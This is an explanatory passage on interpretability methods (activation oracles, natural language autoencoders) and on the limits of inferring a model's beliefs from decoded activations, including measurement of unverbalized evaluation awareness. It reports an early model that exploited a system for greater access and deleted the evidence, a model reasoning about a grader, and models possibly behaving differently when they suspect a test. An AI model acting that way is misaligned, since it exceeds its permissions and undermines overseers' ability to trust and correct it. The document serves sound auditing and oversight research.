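The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer, then one placeholder for each activation, then a question. Instead of overwriting the placeholder's own activation h, Karvonen and colleagues add the target's activation v to it, rescaled to the same length:

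h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), then v shrinks to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length.

A correct answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't show whether the oracle read the answer from the activation or computed it separately. Suppose the activation comes from the end of the sentence "Paris is in Italy" and the question is whether the statement is true. The oracle could detect that the target model represents the sentence as false. It could also recover the words and compute the answer itself, since it started as a copy of the target and contains the same geographical information. Either method would get full marks. Karvonen and colleagues recognized part of this problem and supplied only a single activation for most of these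 examples, because a whole sequence makes it too easy to recover the text.

The user's question can also supply content for the answer. If the user asks for "the secret word in this text", the question itself indicates that there is a secret and that it is one word, so an oracle doesn't need the activation for either detail. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it tends to answer even when it has little information.

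Bauer and colleagues tried to write questions that text inversion would not answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The answer key is what the target went on to write, which is closer to the target's own state than an instruction it was given. It still depends on Sonnet's opinion of what a reader could have guessed. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. With activations from five neighbouring layers, training text written by the target, and a stronger insertion, the score reached 0.44.

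They argue that stronger insertion helps by countering the language prior, the model's tendency to produce ordinary text. A single token rarely determines everything a language model writes, so an activation inserted at normal strength competes with this prior. Doubling the strength raised their score for avoiding unsupported details from 79% to 85%.

### Natural language autoencoders

All of these training sets limit the decoder to properties that someone already knew how to label. The natural language autoencoder does not use labels. Its training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor can closely rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description.

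Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of one model. The target is unchanged and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up. The verbalizer is given a fixed prompt with an activation inserted, along with an instruction to describe that activation in four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, processes the description inside another fixed prompt. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, the reconstructor's activation at the last token comes from processing a prompt that contains a description, not from processing the original text. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a vector) converts this activation into an estimate of the target's activation.

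Writing h for the original activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between original and reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns h̄. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. Suppose also that the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first, an error of 0.08, and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, an error of 0.32. The loss is the average of these errors, 0.20, so the FVE is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6. The FVE doesn't show that the second error is four times the first.

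The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Gibberish would score well if the reconstructor had learned to interpret it, and so would a verbatim copy of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage gibberish by the way they start the training and with a penalty during it. Descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, which is too few to copy many prompts in full, but they do sometimes quote the prompt.

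#### The warm start

When the researchers first tried plain copies of the target, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received a late-layer activation in place of an input token. So they started with supervised training. They cut passages of text at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read each passage and described the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

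Claude wrote its descriptions from the passage, without seeing the activation. The prompt asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that it "deliberately leads the witness". One of their passages, about Korean history, breaks off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude wrote that the title needs completing, which the activation at that token very probably reflects. It also predicted that the coming account of a cabinet meeting will include direct quotations. That is a sensible inference from the passage, but the activation may not encode it, and the verbalizer learns to write this kind of remark either way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the descriptions introduce unknown biases, which they did not study closely, though Claude's style does survive the later training.

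#### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

The main stage of training no longer uses descriptions from Claude. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the candidates that led to smaller errors. At the same time, the reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the true activations. Within a single step, each model is updated as if the other were fixed.

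A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use the checkpoint from which the run began as the reference. The penalty and the warm start together keep the text readable. In early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw the text become garbled while the FVE kept rising.

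The penalty also gives the warm start a lasting influence. For a fixed reconstructor and a penalty of strength β, the best possible verbalizer would write each description with probability

P(z | h) ∝ P₀(z | h) × exp(−‖h − AR(z)‖² / β)

where P₀ is the probability that the warm-started verbalizer gives it. This has the same form as the rule behind the Texas brain decoder, with the warm-started verbalizer as the prior and the reconstructor in the role of the encoding model. (The prior has already seen the activation here, which GPT-1 had not.) Suppose the warm-started verbalizer writes description A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and β is 0.01. If B's reconstruction error is lower by 0.03, B's share rises to 69%. If it is lower by only 0.01, B reaches 23%, and the verbalizer still usually writes A, although B fits the activation better. Real training only approximates this formula,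 but it shows how a phrase that makes little difference to the reconstruction can persist because the warm start favoured it.

The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

An NLA takes no question from the user, so the wording of a question cannot influence its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a theme in an NLA's output than to the same theme in an oracle's answer. But the verbalizer still has the target's knowledge in its weights, and its output tends to reflect Claude's idea of what a language model thinks about.

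### Later changes to the recipe

Bazzani and Mossing made four changes to the NLA, working with the small open model Qwen3-8B. Their standard version was trained to read only layer 24. Some of their tests used "taboo" models, which other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of these models, the standard NLA named the word more often from an earlier layer's activation than from layer 24's. So Bazzani and Mossing built a verbalizer that receives 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24.

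They also added a summary of the earlier text, which is a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all previous positions. The system learns how to set the weights based on the current activation. The summary improved the NLA's estimates of when a passage of old prose was written, but made little difference on the other tests. Access to activations from more positions may also make it easier for the verbalizer to copy the text. When they gave it 12 consecutive activations directly, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

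To reduce false statements, the researchers also changed the last 50 rounds of training. In these rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text up to the decoded token, along with four sampled continuations, and scores each description for accuracy. This score accounts for about half of the variation in the reward. The change made the NLA's claims about the text considerably more accurate. The NLA became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but there was little loss elsewhere. When the researchers applied similar supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at which the winner receives Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA named two wrong universities, Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version supervised throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely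 university setting".

Under the scoring rules, claims that the judge cannot check, including claims about the model's inner state, "earn nothing and cost nothing". The reward therefore improves the statements that a reader could already check against the text. A verbalizer that learns to invent fewer details about the text, such as universities, may also invent fewer motives for the model, but this training doesn't test that. It could instead teach the verbalizer to devote more of its output to the text.

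The fourth change, which Bazzani and Mossing left out of their combined recipe, is meant to save money by covering a long transcript with fewer descriptions. They trained an NLA to describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Averaging dilutes information that appears at only one token, so it suits information that persists over many.

### Use in audits before release

Anthropic uses NLAs in its pre-release model audits. An auditor picks a transcript in which the model did something strange, decodes activations at a number of tokens and looks for recurring themes. Decoding every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so the choice of tokens matters. Training a new NLA for every version of a model would be expensive, so auditors may want to reuse one on a fine-tuned copy, which is a copy given some further training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with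 Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reuse works for light fine-tuning, with a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only in the largest model tested. It also describes decoding the difference between the two models' activations to show what the fine-tuning changed.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. These descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They confirmed this by searching for such data and finding it.

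More recent cases concern motives, for which no such record exists. During training, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit that gave it greater access to a computer system, then deleted the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing, citing the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), write that NLA text described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. The activations may have encoded that motive. But as in the blackmail case, text inversion could also explain the description, since most people would infer the same motive from the transcript.

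Bazzani and Mossing also cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that auditors found NLA text in which the model appeared to reason about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading, so the verbalizer cannot have copied the idea from the transcript. The idea could still have come from the verbalizer's weights, if they link that kind of task with graders.

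## Reverse inference: reasoning from a signal back to a mental state

Suppose an auditor finds "this is a safety evaluation context" in decoded text and concludes that the model suspected a test. The auditor is reasoning from a signal back to a mental state, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. By the early 2000s, it was common in brain imaging. In one study, people in a scanner could punish players who had cheated them in an economic game. Effective punishment was associated with activity in the dorsal striatum, part of a brain system that other studies had linked to reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another study, rats had more activity in the striatum while suckling pups than after receiving cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

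In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack cited both studies as part of an "epidemic" of such reasoning and said his own papers were no exception.

### Poldrack's argument

Poldrack broke the reasoning into three steps:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using mental process X.
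3. So the activity in area Z shows that task A engages process X.

Step 2 is about how often the area is active when the process is going on, but the conclusion depends on how probable the process is when the area is active. For example, nearly everyone with a broken leg limps, but most people who limp don't have a broken leg. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only during process X, but many brain areas take part in several processes. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (Pessoa, 2014) gives the example of the dorsal-medial prefrontal cortex, which contributes to a wide range of cognitive operations and to emotion.

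Bayes' rule shows what is missing. It is easiest to use here in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1:

P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)]

The last term is the odds of the process before anyone looks at the scan. The middle term, called the Bayes factor or likelihood ratio, measures how selective the area is for the process. If an area is active in 90% of studies of process X and in 90% of all other studies, the ratio is 1 and its activity is no evidence of X.

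Poldrack estimated the ratio for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many showed activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

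Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%). The ratio of these rates is 2.26, which Poldrack rounds to 2.3. If the odds that a comparison involves language start out even, activity in Broca's area raises them to 2.26 to 1, a probability of 0.69. By the convention he cites, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence.

The prior should also usually be lower than even odds, because researchers mostly turn to reverse inference when their task was not designed to engage the process. With a prior of 0.10, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. In the BrainMap database, 27% of the studies are about language, and using that share as the prior gives a probability of 0.45. So for a comparison picked at random from BrainMap, activity in Broca's area would still leave language slightly less likely than not.

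A lack of activity is even less informative. The cube was inactive in 81% of language comparisons and 92% of the others, so finding it inactive lowers the probability of language only from a prior of 0.5 to 0.47.

The ratio also depends on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Pessoa points out that Broca's area and language should have been a favourable case for reverse inference, because the two have long been associated.

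### What the replies repair

Other scientists took Poldrack's criticism of reverse inference further than he had. On his blog, he complained that talk of a fallacy had begun to pervade peer reviews (Poldrack, 2013). He wrote that he had never considered reverse inference wholly fallacious, and that he had tried to measure how much we can learn from it and to strengthen it.

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, defended the inference for cases where the task is known. BrainMap's "other comparisons" range from music to movement, and a researcher who knows what people were doing in the scanner can rule most of them out. Suppose people are judging whether two drawings match, and the researcher wants to know whether they silently name the drawings. If the area is active in 60% of studies where people name drawings and 10% of studies where they only compare shapes, the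 ratio is 6. Limiting the comparison to the known task makes the comparison class more relevant and the prior more sensible. But researchers must have measured both rates for that kind of task, and the result doesn't carry over to other tasks. Poldrack replied that Hutzler was using "reverse inference" in a much more restricted sense than usual.

Another defence is to compare two hypotheses by how strongly each predicts the activity, and to conclude only that the activity favours one over the other. This requires no prior. On Poldrack's figures, activity in Broca's area favours language over everything else by 2.26 to 1. The inference is sound, and may be all a researcher needs for many experiments. But a favoured hypothesis can still be improbable, as language is here with a prior of 0.10. The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis, and might be close to 1 if language were compared with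 music instead of everything else.

The most ambitious response was to turn reverse inference into a prediction that can fail. Neurosynth, a project that automatically extracts terms and brain coordinates from thousands of papers, lets a researcher look up which terms are associated with activity at a given point, but the lookup is not enough by itself. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* gives the example of a point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex where Neurosynth gives "reward" a z-score of 5.39. The score is good evidence that some association exists, but it doesn't measure the association's strength or show that the reverse inference is valid. A weak association can get a high z-score with enough papers.

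Schwartz, Thirion and Varoquaux (2013), in *Mapping cognitive ontologies to and from the brain*, trained classifiers on whole-brain maps instead of single locations. They combined 19 studies with 486 participants, labelled each experimental condition with terms such as "faces", "auditory" or "count", and tested the classifiers only on studies left out of training. The better classifiers beat chance, and did about as well when the test studies came from a different laboratory. Classifiers solve much of the problem with reverse inference because they estimate the probability of a term given the activity directly, can use patterns spread across many areas, and have an error rate that anyone can check on new data.

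Schwartz and colleagues also found that two maps from the same study tended to resemble each other more than two maps from different studies of the same condition. A classifier tested on the studies it was trained on could therefore succeed by recognising the study rather than the condition, and they warned that a careless set-up can easily produce "a study detector". They chose labels that described what people saw and were asked to do, rather than the mental processes involved, so that the same labels could be applied across very different experiments.

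In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf distinguishes two uses of reverse inference. In the predictive use, brain activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, as a fever is a sign of infection. In the functional use, the activity carries out the process. Weiskopf accepts that decoders can be excellent for the predictive use, but gives three reasons they are poorly suited to the functional one. First, they pick up activity that may have nothing to do with carrying out the process. In one study, researchers could decode reinforcement from 30% of all voxels, in nearly every major division of the brain. Second, the weights a classifier learns depend on technical settings that trade accuracy against interpretability. Third, classifiers don't track causes, since they work equally well whether they predict a cause from its effect or an effect from its cause.

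### Measuring evaluation awareness that a model does not mention

Anthropic's public summary draws a reverse inference from its NLA results. Anthropic writes that, judging by the NLA's text, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, Claude knew it was being tested. In Poldrack's terms, the argument is that the NLA's text mentions testing, and such text is more common when a model probably believes it is being tested, so the model believes it is being tested.

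To get such figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then checked each description for signs of evaluation awareness. If it found any in at least one of the 50 descriptions, they counted the whole transcript as aware.

The grader had to distinguish text about being in a test from text that only described the kind of task, a distinction the researchers found difficult. For GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, but a remark about an Indian chemistry exam format did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the NLA sometimes names the benchmark for SWE-bench Verified, and phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" also count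 as awareness. The distinction between GPQA and the Indian exam is defensible because only GPQA is a test for AI models. But a tutor can recognise a question from a famous exam without believing that they are being tested.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. But even a small error rate adds up over the 50 descriptions in a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary descriptions, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The much lower flag rates on real usage are therefore better evidence that the grader is reliable than the 97% agreement is.

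The same arithmetic applies to the 26% figure. If flags fell independently, flagging about one description in 170 would be enough to produce that figure. Flags probably cluster in certain transcripts, in which case the share of flagged descriptions would be higher. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that Claude spends a quarter of its time thinking about tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the measure to 16 evaluations, seven about alignment and nine about capabilities. The rate was above 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a suspicion in its output. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned a suspicion in that test either.

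The comparison covered three kinds of real usage. The rate was below 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on, and 4%, or two transcripts out of 50, on Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The third kind was conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. Alignment tests often have similar subject matter, so without this comparison the measure might only be detecting unpleasant topics.

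Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. So the NLA's text was probably right to mention evaluation, but evaluation was the topic of the conversation, not something Claude suspected about its own situation. Two out of 50 is also a small count, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor, so 5% is a weak threshold for saying that an evaluation stands out. A rate of 26% is much harder to explain as noise.

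### What the published rates support

The published rates are enough to calculate how strongly a flag suggests that a transcript came from SWE-bench Verified rather than real usage. The table uses 1%, the upper limit Anthropic gives, as the rate for claude.ai.

| Compared with | Flag rate there | Likelihood ratio | Probability of SWE-bench, from a prior of 50% | From a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
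| claude.ai usage | 1% | 26 | 96% | 21% |
| Claude Code usage | 4% | 6.5 | 87% | 6% |

Counting confirms the lower right-hand figure. Out of 10,000 coding transcripts, suppose 100 are tests from SWE-bench and 9,900 come from Claude Code. The measure flags 26 of the tests and 396 of the Claude Code transcripts, so 26 of the 422 flagged transcripts, or 6%, are tests.

Claude Code is the better comparison under Hutzler's advice to hold the task fixed, because both sets of transcripts are about programming. Using it lowers the ratio from 26 to 6.5, though the small sample makes that number uncertain. Either ratio is much higher than the one for Broca's area. A transcript with no flag is weak evidence in the other direction, lowering a 50% prior only to 43% when the comparison is claude.ai usage.

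But an auditor already knows which transcripts are tests. The auditor wants to know whether the model believed that it was in one, and here the inference has a difficulty that Poldrack's example largely avoids. His database recorded whether a study was about language, and people in a language study almost certainly process language. In Anthropic's data, the known labels are "evaluation" and "deployment". A model can be in a test without suspecting it, or suspect a test when there is none. The overall flag rate mixes these cases:

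0.26 = P(flag | belief) × P(belief) + P(flag | no belief) × P(no belief)

This is one equation with three unknowns, since P(no belief) is just 1 − P(belief). Very different values fit it equally well:

| Transcripts in which Claude believes it is in a test | Flag rate with the belief | Flag rate without it | Share of flags that are correct about the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
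| 80% | 30% | 10% | 92% |
| 0% | not applicable | 26% | 0% |

The flag rate is low in real use, where Claude presumably has few such suspicions. This suggests that the measure rarely flags a model that has no suspicion and is reading ordinary text. But SWE-bench problems look different from ordinary requests, and the controls don't show how often the measure flags an unsuspecting model that is reading something that looks like a benchmark, so they don't rule out the last row.

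The blackmail test is the only evaluation where Claude stated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, so it provides something closer to an independent record of what the model suspected. The NLA measure was lower there than the rate of stated suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If the suspicion takes up 30 tokens out of 3,000, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. But they found no sign of awareness even in the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion, which sampling cannot explain. The measure can therefore miss a suspicion that the model has just written down, so a low score on a safety test is poor evidence that the model believed the scenario was real.

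### Belief, or prompts that look like tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real usage. They also tried to change the belief, using more realistic prompts and steering, and checked whether the measure changed too.

For the realism edits, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations and left the system prompts unchanged. One original was a GPQA question that gave measurements for an unknown compound and four possible answers labelled A to D. In the new version, a chemist says hello, explains that they have just made the compound in the lab, and asks which of the four it is. The rate of NLA-measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise.

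In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld object that a state which tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have moved in the same way. They argue that the experiments show some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but that none of them checks the NLA's further claim that this state is a belief about being in a test. This objection is hard to answer for the realism edits. The rewritten chemistry question is more believable, but it has also lost its lettered answers and exam style. Both hypotheses therefore predict fewer flags, so even a clear drop gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them.

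Probe experiments show that the worry about formatting is realistic. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests. Another model then rewrote the users' requests in benchmark format, for instance as questions with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as benchmark questions. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect.

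Devbunova then trained a new probe on data in which both evaluation and deployment prompts came in both formats. Its error on the rewritten requests dropped to 7.2%, and it correctly labelled all of the conversational evaluation prompts, whereas the first probe had labelled none of them correctly. Devbunova takes this to mean that the new probe had learned the context, but it may instead have learned which data set the prompts came from, like Schwartz and colleagues' study detector. The conversational evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, and an opening line on its own contains little to suggest a test.

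The steering test is better suited to addressing Šekrst and Geld's objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and those on a matched control prompt. They then added or subtracted this difference at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation's size. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the measured awareness of being tested and subtracting it lowered it, even on two where Claude never voiced suspicion. In three alignment evaluations from an earlier audit, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both the awareness Claude voiced and the awareness measured by the NLA.

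Because the two prompts were matched, the difference between them should have more to do with testing than with lettered answers, which makes pure formatting a less convincing explanation. But when researchers add a "testing" signal to activations and the NLA then produces text about testing, this mostly shows that the NLA can read what they put in. The subtraction results are more informative because they suggest that the original flags depended on something similar already in the activations. That something could still be the topic of testing, as in the two Claude Code transcripts, rather than the model's belief about its own situation.

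The direction may also depend on how the researchers worded the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions in the same general way for ten small open models, combining six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of describing ordinary use. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37.

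The wording could even reverse a conclusion. In four models from the same family, Noël changed only the description of ordinary use, and the correlation between a model's size and its awareness score went from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their scores. An NLA doesn't need a pair of prompts to produce its descriptions, so this doesn't directly undermine the flag rates. But the steering test would be more convincing if the researchers repeated it with several wordings.

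There is also evidence that formatting is only part of the explanation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-evaluation, so 0.5 is guessing. The best model reached 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from context, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well fell to about 0.5. But probes on the models' activations stayed above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' own judgments below chance. Steering with vectors for evaluation awareness also changed behaviour on three other tasks, while steering with random vectors did not.

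These results suggest that some models carry a signal about evaluation that their answers don't reveal, as Anthropic also says of Claude. They also make it less clear what to call that signal. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. Poldrack similarly worried that the brain databases' categories for mental processes were too coarse to support precise reverse inferences. "Evaluation awareness" may be too coarse as well, since it covers recognition of a benchmark, a general sense that a scenario looks staged, and an expectation that someone will score the answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is behaving well for an evaluator's benefit cares mostly about the last of these.

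Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness, but say they have shown only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They say the rule that any one of 50 tokens can flag a transcript is arbitrary, and recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions. Weiskopf's predictive use may be enough for that purpose. A developer who wants to find and improve the most artificial-looking tests can use a reliable sign of artificiality whether or not it amounts to a belief. Discounting a model's good behaviour because it "knew" about the test requires the stronger claim that the sign does amount to a belief.

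A model may infer from a prompt's format that it is being tested, so even perfectly separating format from context would not show whether a signal reflects the format or that belief. When Devbunova's first probe labelled a reformatted user request as an evaluation, it was wrong about where the request came from, but it could have been right about what the model believed. A more informative experiment would keep the format and change the model's reason to believe it is being tested. Researchers could give Claude the same multiple-choice question with lettered answers in two conversations, one of which makes clear that the user is a student checking homework. The flags should be equally common in both conversations if they track the format, but rarer in the conversation with the student if they track a belief about being tested.

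## Why decodable information may not be represented or used

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that the flags depended on who the user seemed to be, not on the format of the question. They could then decode from Claude's activations whether it had reason to suspect a test, but they still wouldn't know whether Claude used that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but nothing in the body uses the hand bones to keep track of age.

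Neuroscientists have often assumed that when they can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this assumption the decoder's dictum and argues that it is false. The paper finds the dictum stated or implied in influential studies and reviews, several of them by the people who developed the decoding methods.

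### The decoder's dictum, step by step

Its supporters rarely spell out why they believe it, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed the argument:

1. If a decoder can tell two experimental conditions apart from neural activity, the activity contains information about those conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in patterns of activity, there must be some way to decode it, because the brain has to decode its own signals.
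3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that lets the rest of the system use it.
4. A linear classifier is a fair stand-in for the rest of the system. It adds up weighted inputs, which is roughly what a neuron does with the signals it receives.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, the brain probably represents it.

Step 1 is true almost by definition once controls have ruled out a language prior or an artefact. But "information about the conditions" can include information about anything that correlates with them. If the faces in a study happen to be brighter than the houses, activity that reflects only brightness still contains information about faces, and a decoder can use it to tell the two apart.

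Step 2 is also reasonable, but it supports inferring decodability from representation, and the dictum is the reverse inference. Even when information is represented, a particular decoder may fail to recover it. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study of the regions of the macaque brain that respond to faces. Single-neuron recordings show that the front regions strongly encode whose face the animal is looking at, yet decoders using fMRI could not recover the face's identity. A failure to decode is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

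They grant step 3, at least for the sake of argument. The retina shows why format is part of that step. Its output contains all the information about a scene that the visual system can act on, including whether there is a cat, but later neurons can't easily extract the cat's presence from that output. Much of visual processing converts the information into a more usable form.

That leaves the linear classifier as a stand-in for the brain, a step Ritchie and colleagues reject. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, which neuroscientists understand unusually well. Neurons in V1 respond most to edges at particular angles, and those tuned to the same angle sit together in columns. A typical fMRI voxel is wider than a column, so it mixes neurons tuned to different angles and should respond about equally to every angle. Yet linear classifiers can decode from V1 activity which angle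 a person is looking at, and nobody is sure how.

Part of the answer must be that classifiers can combine very weak signals. Suppose each voxel responds more to vertical stripes than to horizontal ones, by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. A decoder that uses one voxel will be right about 54% of the time, but one that combines 100 such voxels will be right about 84% of the time if their noise is independent.

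The slight preference could have several causes. Each voxel may contain a few more columns of one kind than another. V1's map of the visual field may favour certain angles in certain places. Or the decoder may be responding to activity caused by the edges of the striped patch rather than the stripes inside it. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the biases in these explanations are, in an important sense, artefacts of how the data reach the classifier. The brain does represent angles in V1, so the decoder's output matches the truth, but the information it used may differ from the information the brain uses.

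Most neurons in brain area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is more specialized for motion than V5/MT+.

Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier will use any difference between the conditions that improves its accuracy. They conclude that decoding shows information is latent in neural activity, but not that the brain uses it or even could use it.

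Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate the gap between decodable and used information by dividing the brain around the region under study. Everything before the region acts as an encoder that turns sensory signals into the region's code, and everything after it acts as a decoder that uses the code to produce behaviour. An encoding model describes the encoder. If it predicts the region's responses to new stimuli, researchers can conclude that the responses vary systematically with the model's features. A decoding model replaces the brain's decoder. Neither model includes measurements of what the brain's later stages do.

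An encoding model can also predict accurately from features in the wrong format. A calculator stores 5 as 101 and 6 as 110. A researcher who had never heard of binary could build a table that predicts every stored digit from the decimal number. The predictions would be perfect because each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number, even though the calculator doesn't store decimal digits.

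### Four meanings of "represents"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "represents". Someone who claims that a state represents X may mean any of these things:

- The state carries information about X, so that observing it changes how probable X is.
- It carries that information in a format that later stages of the same system can read.
- Later stages do read it, and it makes a difference to what they do.
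- It can be wrong about X. There is something the state is supposed to indicate, and it can indicate this falsely.

Smoke over a forest carries information about fire, in a format convenient for a ranger with binoculars. But the ranger isn't part of the forest, and nothing in the forest uses the smoke to respond to the fire. The smoke can't be wrong, either. If it comes from a stage machine and a ranger infers a fire, the ranger has made the mistake. In a smoke alarm, by contrast, smoke changes an electrical signal in the sensor, and the alarm's circuit uses that signal to control whether the alarm sounds. If burnt toast sets it off, people call this a false alarm, because the signal is supposed to indicate fire and there isn't one. The alarm's signal represents fire in all four senses, while the smoke does so only in the weakest.

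If a probe can distinguish an activation from the end of a Spanish passage from the activations of French passages, the activation carries information about the language. A linear probe's success suggests that this information is in a simple format. The model's own layers could probably extract it too, since they begin by taking weighted sums. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, as in the study described at the end of this section.

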